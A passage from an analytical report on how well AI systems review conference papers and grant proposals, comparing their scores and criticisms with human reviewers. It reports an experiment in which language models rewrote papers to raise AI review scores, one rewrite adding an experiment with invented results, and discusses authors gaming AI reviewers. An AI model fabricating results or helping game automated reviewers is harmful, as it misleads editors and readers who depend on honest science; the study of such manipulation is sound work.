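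The errors behind these averages differ greatly. The Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that ICLR had rejected, while one NeurIPS committee accepted 17% of the papers that the other had rejected. The table applies both sets of error rates to 1,000 submissions, using ICLR's 2025 acceptance rate of 32%.

| | Accepts from the 320 that ICLR accepted | Accepts from the 680 that ICLR rejected | Total accepted |
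|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee | 154 | 116 | 270 |
| Automated Reviewer | 266 | 354 | 620 |

The AI system would accept nearly twice as many papers as ICLR did. Its decisions would match about 59% of ICLR's, compared with 72% for the human committee and 68% for a rule that rejects everything. The human error rates come from a more selective conference, so a second ICLR committee would probably accept more than 270 papers. Balanced accuracy doesn't show this difference because the AI system's high sensitivity offsets its low specificity.

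An AI reviewer's leniency depends heavily on the language model it uses. *GUIDE* (2025) reports results for an earlier version of the same reviewing system with three models, all much less capable than those of late 2026. On ICLR 2025 papers, the system accepted 17% with GPT-4.1-nano, 69% with QwQ-32B and 85% with DeepSeek-R1. With each model, it was right less often than a rule that rejects every paper.

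A conference can correct for leniency by ignoring the scores and accepting the top third of papers, but this works only if the model ranks papers well. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) explains why in terms of how much human scores still vary once the AI score is known. Human scores add no information if the model scores every paper too high by the same amount, but they supply almost all of it if the model gives nearly every paper a 6. Scores that are too close together are therefore a worse fault than scores that are too high, since no pass mark can separate papers with the same score.

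*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) found both faults in newer models. The study used 300 ICLR 2026 papers on similar topics: 100 orals, 100 posters and 100 rejected papers. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each reviewed every paper once.

| Median score | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
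| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models gave accepted papers clearly higher scores than rejected ones, but none distinguished orals from posters. Gemini gave the most lenient scores, including an 8 ("accept, good paper") for 16 of the rejected papers. None of the models gave a 0 or a 10, the lowest and highest scores on the scale, although human reviewers gave both.

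I would not be fair to the models to treat the missing distinction between posters and orals as proof of poor judgement.

Each human figure averages several reviewers' scores, while each model gave one review on a scale with only six possible scores. The human scores also influenced which papers became orals. The 2021 human committees barely agreed on which papers should rank highest.

### Can an AI system replace a reviewer?

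Results like Jiang and Ng's invite a simple inference: if the AI agrees with reviewers as well as they agree with each other, it can replace one of them. For a single seat on a single panel, this is roughly right. Suppose that any two human reviewers correlate at 0.18, as at ICLR 2026, and that an AI reviewer also correlates with each human at 0.18. Suppose too that AI reviewers correlate with each other at 0.49, as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. For a panel of four whose scores all have the same spread, the average score correlates with the verdict of a very large pool of human reviewers at

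4 × √0.18 / √(4 + 2 × the sum of the six correlations between panel members)

| Panel | Correlation with the large pool |
|---|---|
| 4 humans | 0.68 |
| 3 humans, 1 AI | 0.68 |
| 2 humans, 2 AIs | 0.65 |
| 1 human, 3 AIs | 0.60 |
| 4 AIs | 0.54 |

Replacing one of the four human reviewers with an AI makes the result no worse, but replacing all four makes it much worse, even though each AI reviewer is individually as good as a human. Averaging removes much of the human reviewers' personal opinion, but not the errors that the AI reviewers share. A thousand of these AI reviewers would reach only 0.61, less than three humans (0.63). Copies of a single model would probably do worse, because they should agree with each other more than models from two different companies do.

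The two models seem to agree with each other mostly because of something that human reviewers do not share. If the models shared only the human reviewers' common view of a paper, their correlation would be about 0.26 × 0.12 / 0.18, or 0.17, far below the actual 0.49. The extra agreement could come from shared error or from real merit that humans overlook. Baumann and colleagues think shared biases from training are the more likely explanation.

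In an experiment that supports this, they had GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the 60 papers in response to an AI review, without any new research, for about $0.25 a paper. Over 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and reviewing model, AI scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. In five papers that had gained at least a point, most of the changes were stylistic, but one rewrite had added an experiment with invented results. The trick worked on reviewing models from two companies, whereas one that works on a single human reviewer gains an author little elsewhere. Human reviewers might also have preferred the rewritten papers, but the experiment tested only AI reviewers.

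Baumann and colleagues compared review scores with acceptance decisions for 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had received both human reviews and reviews flagged as AI-generated. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. It was 0.82 for the average human score and 0.71 for the average AI score. The gap is partly because a typical paper had more human reviews to average. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the AUC was 0.80 for human scores and 0.75 for AI scores. Area chairs may also have given less weight to reviews that looked machine-written, which would lower the AI figure even if those reviews were sound.

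Agreement scores are particularly uninformative about unusual papers. Suppose 100 papers use an unfamiliar method, and any human committee would accept a random 20 of them. An AI reviewer biased against the method rejects all 100. It agrees with a human committee on 80 papers, while a second human committee would agree with the first on only 68 on average (4 accepted by both and 64 rejected by both), so the AI reviewer scores higher by rejecting every paper that uses the method. A paper submitted to three conferences with human committees has about a 49% chance of being accepted by at least one, but no chance if all three use the same AI reviewer. Cortes and Lawrence argue more generally that if a process is going to make errors, varied errors can keep a type of paper from being rejected everywhere.

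High consistency alone does not make reviews good. *APRES* (2026) repeated the NeurIPS comparison with committees of language models, found that they generally disagreed less than the human committees, and concluded that they gave a more reliable signal of quality. But Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly, and be useless, if both accepted papers according to the number of references.

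AI reviews are also entering the records that researchers use as the human standard. *An AI-Driven Open-Access Platform for Human and AI Scientists* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small 2025 conference where three AI reviewers assessed each of 114 submissions and a human expert made the final decision. The AI scores correlated with those decisions at 0.43, but if the experts read the AI reviews first, some of that agreement comes from the AI's influence on them, as with the Home Office's colour ratings. ICLR now has the same problem on a larger scale, since about a fifth of its 2026 reviews were flagged as AI-generated. A new model tested against those reviews is partly being compared with older models. Reviews from before 2023 largely avoid this, but a new model may have seen those papers and their decisions during training.

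## AI peer review judged by the content of the reviews

Two reviewers can give a paper the same 4 out of 10, one because it lacks a control group and the other because they misread a table. Only the first review would help an author or an editor, but comparing scores or decisions cannot show this difference.

The alternative is to check each criticism in a review separately. An expert in the paper's field judges whether the criticism is correct, whether it matters, and whether the reviewer supported it. This doesn't treat past decisions as the standard, but it takes a lot of work, because the expert has to know the paper well. Two easier methods are to plant known errors in papers and see whether a reviewer finds them, and to ask the people who received the reviews what they thought. The first conference to give every paper an AI review used both.

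### An AI review for every paper

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which all 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review got one clearly labelled AI review. The system wrote all the reviews in less than a day for under $1 a paper, and OpenAI covered the cost.

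The system used GPT-5, OpenAI's most capable available model at the time but well behind those of late 2026. A separate program first converted each PDF to text, because GPT-5 misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF. GPT-5 then examined the paper in five stages: its story (the problem and the claimed contribution), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check results and mathematics, and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and wrote a final version. A second model screened the reviews for problems such as revealing an author's identity, and people inspected the ones it flagged. In 100 sampled reviews with 1,356 references, the team found only one real mistake, a wrong venue.

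The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewers. They could still affect decisions, because the senior committee members who decided which papers went on to the second phase could read them. Among committee members who answered a survey, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. Every paper got an AI review, so there was no comparison group for testing whether those changes improved the conference's decisions.

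### Planted errors

Biswas and colleagues tested what the system could detect by having a newer model, GPT-5.4, insert errors into copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference. This produced 783 papers with one inserted error each, such as a missing comparison or a misinterpreted result. Another model judged whether each review had identified the error. Two people checked 40 of these judgements, and both accepted all but one.

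| Kind of error | Caught by a single-prompt review | Caught by the full system | Sampled errors that both human checkers considered valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 26% | 45% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 43% | 64% | 22 of 35 |

The five-stage system clearly beat a single prompt on the same papers, but the 64% is harder to interpret. The system did worst on presentation and significance, where the checkers thought fewer than half of the sampled errors were worth raising, so some of its misses were probably reasonable. Leakage could also have inflated the figure, because the original papers were public and a system that can search the web might find the undamaged versions.

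The figures also measure only sensitivity, so a reviewer that complained about everything would score close to 100%. False alarms are difficult to count with this method because published papers contain errors that nobody planted, and an unexpected criticism may well be right. Without human reviewers' results on the same altered papers, we can't tell whether 64% is better or worse than a typical human reviewer would do.

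### What a satisfaction survey can't show

The survey drew 5,834 responses from authors and committee members, each about one review, human or AI. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about the review from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored better than human reviews on six of nine criteria. The largest differences in their favour were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61), and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54) and the research design (0.49). AI reviews were rated worse for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). In written comments, the most common complaint was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance.

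These are the opinions of people who chose to respond and who knew which reviews came from an AI. An author can't mark a review down for missing an error that the author has also missed, and a false criticism can look thorough to someone who doesn't check it. Human reviews also came with ratings that could sink a paper, which gave authors more reason to resent them. (Resentment is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since authors of accepted papers also found the AI reviews more thorough.)

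The overall averages also mix authors and committee members in different proportions. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors rated every review, human or AI, half a point lower than committee members did, AI reviews would average 0.18 points higher without being any better. Biswas and colleagues avoided this problem by also comparing human and AI reviews within each group, and found a stronger preference for AI reviews among authors.

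It is also unclear how much the human reviewers used AI themselves. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, points out that the account of the pilot does not address this. If many of them used chatbots, the survey compared a purpose-built AI system with a mixture of people and general-purpose AI.

### Forty-five scientists check the criticisms

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used 82 papers whose original reviews and pre-review manuscripts were both public. All were from *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*. In late 2025, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the same manuscripts. They could read supplementary files and code and search the web, except for the publishers' sites. The researchers split the human and AI reviews into 2,960 separate points, and 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging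 points about papers in their own fields.

The scientists first decided whether a point was correct. If it was, they rated it significant (2), marginally significant (1) or not significant (0). If it was at least marginally significant, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. A point was "fully positive" if it was correct, significant and sufficiently supported. For each paper, the scientist also named the best and worst human reviewer.

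| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92% | 1.39 | 92% | 48% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79% | 1.30 | 90% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 1.61 | 97% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 1.53 | 97% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 1.56 | 90% | 50% |

All three AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct points were more significant on average. GPT-5.2 had a higher share of fully positive points than the best human. The other two models' shares were not statistically different from the best human's, and all three models had higher shares than the worst human.

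These shares favour short lists, though. The AI reviewers could make at most five points and were told to include only significant ones. The human reviews averaged nearly nine points, and people who list everything they notice will include some trivia. The top-rated humans were less selective than GPT-5.2 but gave about twice as much useful criticism. In total, the scientists rated points from these humans as fully positive 544 times, compared with 259 times for points from GPT-5.2. The researchers say that averaging by paper removes the effect of length, but it only stops long reviews from dominating the total and doesn't show how humans would do with the same limit.

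The design also put the AI reviewers at a disadvantage because the "top-rated human" was the scientist's favourite from a panel of usually three, and therefore better than a typical reviewer. The answer sheets identified the AI reviewers, which could have swayed the scientists in either direction. Two scientists who rated the significance of the same point chose the same level only 60% of the time. Averaging over 82 papers reduces this noise, but it would not remove a shared preference, such as one for the neatly quoted evidence that the AI reviewers had to provide.

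Because journals had eventually published all 82 papers, the study has a form of the selective labels problem and cannot measure how well an AI reviewer recognises a manuscript that should never be published.

The scientists' written comments help to explain the errors. The most common complaint, made in 54 of 260 negative comments, was that the AI reviewers did not know a field's customs. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing details of its analysis, but the expert replied that CERN, the laboratory behind the experiment, keeps this material internal and does not expect authors to share it. Another 37 comments concerned errors like Claude Opus 4.5's claim that an air pollution paper had failed to correct a known bias, when the paper included an equation for correcting it. The most common praise was for statistical and methodological rigour (45 of 132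 positive comments), followed by reading the authors' code (28), which one expert admitted rarely doing because it takes so long.

### How often reviewers make the same point

The study also measured how often reviewers made the same point, meaning the same criticism of the same part of the paper. On average, an AI reviewer made 27.1% of the points that a human reviewer made, about the same as another human did (25.8%). About 26% of the AI reviewers' points matched nothing in the human reviews, and the scientists judged 82% of these to be correct.

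AI reviewers make the same points as each other far more often than human reviewers do. When the researchers paired every point in one review with every point in another, 21.0% of the pairs from two different AI reviewers matched, compared with 3.1% from two humans. These percentages are not comparable with the recovery rates, because they count pairs of points rather than individual points. If two people make eight points each and have two in common, each has recovered 25% of the other's points, but only two of the 64 possible pairs (3.1%) match.

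Short reviews raise the percentage of pairs of points that match. If two reviews make four points each, a recovery rate of 25% means that one of the 16 pairs matches, or 6.3%. The AI reviews were about half as long as the human ones, so length explains some of the sevenfold gap, but it can't explain most of it. At 21%, more than three of the 16 pairs match, so most points in one AI review probably have a counterpart in the other.

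The human figure is also quite uncertain. GPT-5.4 judged the 65,704 pairs, and on a hand-labelled sample it found 87.1% of true matches but also declared 3.2% of non-matches to be matches. GPT-5.4 reported matches for 6.0% of human pairs, so about half of those were probably false. The correction is

true share = (6.0% − 3.2%) / (87.1% − 3.2%) × 100% ≈ 3.3%

The margin of error runs from zero to 7.7% for human pairs and from 16.2% to 25.4% for AI pairs. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference between human and AI reviewers is well supported, though its exact size is uncertain.

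To see what this means for a panel, the researchers combined the reviews of 53 papers in different ways.

| Panel | Points per paper | Points that only one member raised | Of these, fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 humans | 25.8 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| 2 humans, 1 AI | 21.4 | 10.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 human, 2 AIs | 17.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 AIs | 12.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

On a panel of three human reviewers, replacing one with an AI doesn't reduce the number of useful points that only one member raises, and it gives authors less to read. Replacing all three cuts the number of such points by more than half. Similarly, when panels averaged their scores, including one AI did no harm, but including several did because their scores were too alike.

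The table is somewhat unfair to the all-AI panel. It leaves out every point that two or more members raised, and those probably include many of the most important flaws. The limit of five points also restricts what an AI reviewer can add. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 make up to 15 points, it recovered 42% of the best human points (those that were fully positive), up from 27%.

Editors should also give less weight to agreement among AI reviewers. A flaw that three people raise independently is probably real, because human reviewers rarely raise the same points, but three AI reviewers might all make the same mistake about what CERN publishes. Some of the points AI reviewers share may be little more than stock questions. Baumann and colleagues found the phrase "how does the method handle" in Claude Sonnet 4.5's reviews of 21.7% of papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's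 own reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.

### When authors write for the AI reviewer

The planted-error benchmark and the 45-scientist study used papers whose authors were presumably writing for human reviewers. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, argues that authors will adapt once AI reviews affect editors' decisions. Editors can't observe scientific quality directly, so they rely on signs of it, such as whether a result survives small changes to the analysis. If an AI reviewer reports a sign and editors act on it, the sign becomes a criterion for which research gets attention. Even honest authors who want to be published will then put more effort into producing that sign and less into things the AI does not measure, such as better theory. Some authors will also try to manipulate AI reviewers outright.

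Invented numbers show how this could invalidate a retrospective test. Suppose 300 of 1,000 papers are sound, and 80% of the sound papers and 20% of the weak ones report that their result survives such changes. Of the 380 papers that report this, 240 (63%) are sound, so it looks like a useful sign of soundness. Now suppose the AI reviewer starts rewarding it, and 95% of sound papers and 80% of weak ones include it, perhaps because authors choose changes that were unlikely to matter. Of the 845 papers that now include it, only 285 (34%) are sound, barely more than the 30% among all papers, so the test is nearly worthless for the new papers even though it was accurate for the old ones.

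How quickly this would happen is unknown. Hullman relies on economic theory and examples rather than measurements of authors' behaviour. Adaptation can also improve papers, as when an author runs an AI reviewer before submitting and corrects a faulty proof. The team behind the 45-scientist study already offers a free tool for this purpose. The conference's AI reviewer would then find fewer errors because fewer remained. It would also find fewer if authors learned to hide their errors, so experts would have to check new papers to tell which had happened. Authors have always written for human reviewers too, but a single AI system that reads every paper would give them all the same reviewer to write for.

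The danger also depends on the kind of check. Hullman separates integrity checks, such as looking for fake citations or running the authors' code, from attempts to measure scientific value. If an integrity check leads an author to remove fake citations, the author has done what the conference wanted. Judging papers by signs of scientific value is riskier because authors can produce those signs without improving the science. The AAAI system did some of each, checking equations and assessing significance.

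Baumann and colleagues argue that AI reviewers should not be used until they can resist gaming and preserve a diversity of views. Hullman replies that any system relying on signals of quality can be gamed. She instead wants developers to state what each signal is supposed to reveal, which decision it should affect, when it fails, how reviewers might misread it, and how authors might adapt to it. Baumann and colleagues also want conferences to publish prompts so that outsiders can audit them, but Biswas and colleagues withheld their exact prompts to make it harder for authors to tailor papers to the system.

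Biswas and colleagues argue for using AI as an assistant. Conferences are short of reviewers, and AI and people seem to notice different things. In their survey, 46.6% of committee members agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. If both judgements are right, an extra AI review adds information, and leaving out scores limits its influence on the decision.

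Hullman doubts that human oversight is enough of a safeguard. If the developers can't say how much a warning should count, a busy reviewer is unlikely to know either, and people tend to rely too heavily on a system's output (automation bias). The 13.8% who reported changing their evaluation suggest a modest influence, but people may not notice being influenced. The pilot also did not reduce the number of human reviews, and some respondents complained that the length of the AI reviews created extra work.

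AI can also help by commenting on the human reviews instead of the paper. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at ICLR 2025 that gave reviewers suggestions for making vague comments more specific, which they could ignore. In a randomised trial covering more than 20,000 reviews, 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, which became clearer and more informative. Because people still judge the paper, this use of AI gives authors much less new opportunity to game the review.

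For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS set up an experiment that randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work alone, with open-ended help from a language model, or with structured help from one. Area chairs then rate the reviews without knowing which reviewers had help. The reviewers who work alone provide the comparison group that the AAAI pilot lacked. The experiment will provide little evidence about how authors adapt to AI-assisted review, because they have not yet had several years of AI-assisted decisions to learn from.

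## Language models scoring past grant proposals in Britain and Sweden

Research funders publish far less than conferences like ICLR, and they normally keep reviewers' scores and rejected proposals confidential. As a result, there was almost no published evidence until 2026 on how well language models score grant proposals. The largest test so far used the files of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes the British government's research funding. Applications to UKRI rose by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. If both figures cover the same schemes, an applicant's chance of success fell by more than two-thirds.

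### A test on UKRI's own files

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) used 2,267 proposals from four funding calls in 2023. Two of UKRI's research councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), had run two calls each. Academics first review each proposal and score it from 1 to 6. UKRI drops the proposals with low average scores, and members of a funding panel give each remaining proposal a provisional score from 0 to 10. The panel then meets and agrees on a ranking.

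Because the files were confidential, the researchers had to work on a UKRI-controlled cloud system with no internet access. This ruled out ChatGPT and similar services, which run on their companies' computers, so they used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run offline. They tried four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and two models that reason at length before answering, DeepSeek R1 32B and Qwen 3 32B. The best was Gemma 3 27B, a medium-sized model from early 2025 that was well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

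The instructions contained the funders' own assessment criteria. The researchers wrote a short and a long version of the instructions, combined each with five wordings of the request, and averaged Gemma's ten scores for each proposal. Averaging brings out small differences. For example, a proposal with eight 4s and two 5s averages 4.2, which ranks it above one with ten 4s.

Gemma gave higher scores than the reviewers, with averages of 4.6 to 4.9 in the four calls compared with their 4.1 to 4.4, and its scores were only about a third as spread out. The researchers therefore compared rankings. The table gives the average rank correlations for each call.

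| Call | Proposals | Two reviewers | Gemma and one reviewer | Two panellists | Gemma and one panellist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC 1 | 524 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| EPSRC 2 | 709 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| ESRC 1 | 282 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| ESRC 2 | 752 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Average | | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

Gemma's correlation with the reviewers' average score was higher, at 0.26. It would be easy to set this beside the 0.24 between two reviewers and conclude that Gemma does better than a human, but an average is an easier target than one person's score. If the average covers three reviewers, a fourth reviewer should correlate with it at

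0.24 × √3 / √(1 + 2 × 0.24) = 0.34

The same formula converts Gemma's 0.19 with single reviewers to about 0.26, so Gemma's two results are equivalent. The fair comparisons are 0.19 with 0.24, or 0.26 with 0.34, and Gemma is lower in both.

The agreement ceiling (the square root of the correlation between two reviewers) is √0.24, or 0.49. Gemma reached 38% of it on average and between 36% and 40% in every call. The AI reviewers of conference papers did better, at 66% for Jiang and Ng's tool and 61% for GPT-5.1. Thelwall and colleagues calculate that someone who used Gemma to choose the better of two proposals would agree with the reviewers' average 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

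They suggest that a model might replace one reviewer. The calculation used earlier for conference panels gives a rough estimate of the effect. The average score of three human reviewers would correlate at 0.70 with the verdict of a very large pool of reviewers. The correlation would be 0.62 for two humans alone and 0.66 for two humans with Gemma. Gemma would therefore add about half as much as a third human, provided that UKRI first rescaled Gemma's scores to match the spread of human scores.

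### What the models and the panellists had read

The models read only two sections of each proposal, the "vision" and the "approach". UKRI had not supplied the sections on data management, the team's ability, ethics and costs, although the models were still instructed to consider them. Thelwall and colleagues reasonably describe their correlations as conservative. If the two sections account for half of the variance in what reviewers agree on, even a perfect reader of them would correlate with one reviewer at only 0.49 × √0.5, or 0.35, and Gemma's 0.19 would be 53% of the possible correlation instead of 38%. Nobody knows the real share, and we can't tell from the study how much of Gemma's shortfall is due to the missing pages.

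The panel figures are harder to interpret because each panellist had read the reviewers' scores and comments before scoring. Panellists agreed with each other at 0.38 and with Gemma at only 0.14, which looks bad for the model, but the panellists' shared reading could have produced the higher figure. If the reviewers' average explained 38% of the variance in each panellist's scores, any two panellists would correlate at 0.38 even if their own opinions were completely unrelated. A ceiling calculated from this figure would be misleading, because the formula would count any reviewers' errors that the panellists had copied as part of the proposal's quality.

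Panellists may also really agree more. They score many proposals in the same call, so they may use the scale more consistently than a reviewer who sees only one. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need panel scores from before the panellists saw the reviews, or a model that had read the reviews too.

Panel scores also exist only for shortlisted proposals. In one ESRC call, they averaged 8.15 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 0.46, and such small differences between good proposals are hard for anyone to reproduce. Gemma's correlation with panellists was lowest in this call, at 0.08. But shortlisting alone can't explain why panellists agreed with each other more than with Gemma, because both comparisons used only shortlisted proposals.

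A stronger model might do better, though the study gives little basis for predicting how much. The largest Gemma did much better than the smallest, but it also did better than the two reasoning models. Nobody has published scores from a leading 2026 model on these files.

### The Swedish archive

*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) tested models on 142 applications for postdoctoral fellowships submitted to the Swedish Medical Research Council in 1994. Sandström and Thelwall could obtain the applications because Sweden treats grant applications to public bodies as official documents that anyone may request. The council's experts had scored the research question, the methods and the applicant's competence from 0 to 4. Sandström and Thelwall scanned the printed pages, translated the Swedish ones with Gemma and checked the results by hand.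 They told each model several times that the year was 1994 so that it would not give the science lower scores for being old.

Gemma 3 27B again did best. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the experts' when it read only titles and summaries. For 26 applications that had gone to two panels, the panels' scores correlated at 0.62, which implies that a model's correlation with the experts could reach at most 0.79. Gemma reached about 42% of that ceiling. With so few applications, the true correlation between panels could be between 0.32 and 0.81, which would put Gemma's share between 37% and 58%. These applications may also have been unusual, since the council used two panels when a project seemed to cross disciplines.

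In 1997 Agnes Wold and Christine Wennerås used this archive for a study in *Nature*, which found that women had to be far more productive than men to get the same score. It became one of the most cited studies of prejudice in peer review. If the finding is right, a model that matched the experts perfectly would also penalise women, as the program at St George's did.

The 1997 finding of bias against women is now in dispute, and one of its critics co-authored the AI test. Sandström (2024), in *Reproducibility*, re-examined the original applications and assessment sheets and reports errors in the 1997 data and questionable steps in the analysis. After he normalised the data, men were at a disadvantage. Because the two analyses disagree about which sex the experts favoured, the archive can't serve as a clear example of scores biased against women or as a neutral standard.

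Sandström and Thelwall did not report whether the models treated men and women differently. They removed personal information before the models read the applications. This was sensible for privacy and prevented a model from reacting to a name, but it also meant the models rated "applicant competence" without knowing who the applicant was. A model could still pick up indirect signs of sex, such as a topic that more women study. The obvious experiment is to repeat Collier's test from St George's, with invented male and female names on the same applications.

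The correlation can't replace that experiment, because even a severe prejudice changes it very little. Suppose that half of the applicants are women, that they are as good as the men, and that prejudice puts their average score 0.6 standard deviations below the men's. If the council funds the top 20%, about 29% of the men and 12% of the women get a fellowship. If the correlation between panels is 0.62, a perfect judge who shared the prejudice would correlate with one panel at √0.62, or 0.79. Without the prejudice, theorrelation would be √(0.62 − 0.09), or 0.73, where 0.09 is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the gap between the sexes. A test on 142 applications could easily miss a difference that small.

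### Why reading less seemed to work better

Gemma's correlation with the experts fell from 0.33 to 0.24 when it was given the full Swedish proposals as well as the titles and summaries. Three other models also did slightly or clearly worse with full texts, while Qwen 3 32B stayed at 0.25. The declines are odd, since the methods are mostly in the full text.

The difference may be partly chance. With 142 applications, the margin of error around 0.33 runs from roughly 0.17 to 0.47, and Sandström and Thelwall conclude that neither kind of input was clearly better. A real difference is also plausible, because the models had no access to the figures and a long document contains more details that can affect a model's score, many of which have little to do with the experts' scores. The models' scores also agreed less with each other on full texts, which fits this explanation.

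Whatever the cause, the detailed plans gave the models no measurable benefit. Sandström and Thelwall infer that the scores are "pattern-based guesses" and not evaluations in any meaningful sense. A model may have learned, for example, which topics and methods reviewers in a field tend to like. Their inference seems right for these models, although a good summary contains real information about a project, and busy human reviewers may form much of their opinion from it too. A more direct test would be to plant a serious flaw in the methods section and see whether the score falls.

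The difference matters to funders even if the correlation stays the same, because a guess from the topic will tend to favour whatever reviewers liked in the past, and applicants can exploit it by rewriting their summaries.

### Do experts' scores predict results?

So far the standard has been expert opinion. Thelwall and colleagues defend it as the best available, but admit that nobody knows how good reviewers are at picking the best proposals. Later outcomes could help answer this, and the best data come from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research.

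Li and Agha (2015; annotated in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*) studied 137,215 NIH grants awarded from 1980 to 2008. They compared each grant's percentile score, where 0 is best, with the publications that credited the grant, citations to those publications, and patents. Among applicants with similar publication records, previous grants and institutions, a score one standard deviation worse (about 10 points) was associated with 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations. The reviewers were therefore apparently judging more than the applicants' CVs.

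*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. Within this group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. In pairs of one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant had the better score only 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

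The two papers' numbers are compatible, although their conclusions sound contradictory. The average grant in Li and Agha's data received 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% drop is about 44 citations, less than a tenth of that standard deviation. A difference of that size is reliable when averaged over thousands of grants but almost useless for choosing between two good proposals. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top 20% of proposals, which would then be chosen among by lottery.

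Scores from reviewers who work on similar research may be more informative. In *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024) analysed individual evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder. They used a language model to measure how closely each proposal resembled the reviewer's own publications, and counted the closest quarter of matches as expert evaluations. When an expert ranked a proposal one fifth of the scale lower, it later produced 20% fewer publications and 63% fewer citations. Scores from other reviewers did not significantly predict either outcome. But experts also made large errors when they gave top scores, apparently because they overrated work in their own area.

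A model's scores can match the average reviewer's while missing what a specialist knows, or differ from the average because they are closer to the specialist's. Thelwall and colleagues treat all reviewers alike in their correlations, so the UKRI result can't be used to distinguish these cases.

### Rejected projects leave almost no record

All these outcome studies share the selective labels problem. The NIH and Novo Nordisk researchers counted publications that acknowledged the grant, which a project that never got a grant can't have. Li and Agha say they cannot directly test whether NIH rejects high-potential proposals.

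Their data show how selected cases can mislead. About 1% of the funded grants had scores worse than 50, and among these, worse scores went with more citations. Officials had funded them as exceptions, probably because they saw something the score had missed. An analyst who had only these grants might conclude that reviewers favour research that is later cited less.

Franzoni and colleagues tried to correct for selection statistically. They estimated each proposal's chance of funding from its scores and other information, including how many proposals the reviewer had to judge that month. They then used that estimate to adjust the relationship between scores and outcomes among funded projects. The method assumes that a reviewer's workload affects the funding decision but is unrelated to the quality of the research. This is plausible, but checking the result would require outcomes for the unfunded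 proposals, which are missing. Even their finding that experts are accurate when they give low scores comes only from proposals that the foundation funded anyway.

Researchers could also follow the rejected applicants instead of their projects, but the award itself affects applicants' later careers. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, cite a 2018 Dutch study of early-career applicants who scored just above or just below the funding line. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers, partly because the losers applied less often. A model that predicted who would later succeed might therefore only be predicting who had won the first grant.

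Franzoni and colleagues also describe a partial solution from a 2017 study by Danielle Li, who searched for published articles with titles similar to those of funded and unfunded NIH applications. This method finds some rejected ideas that were published anyway, but not projects that ended for lack of funding.

### UKRI's retrospective trial

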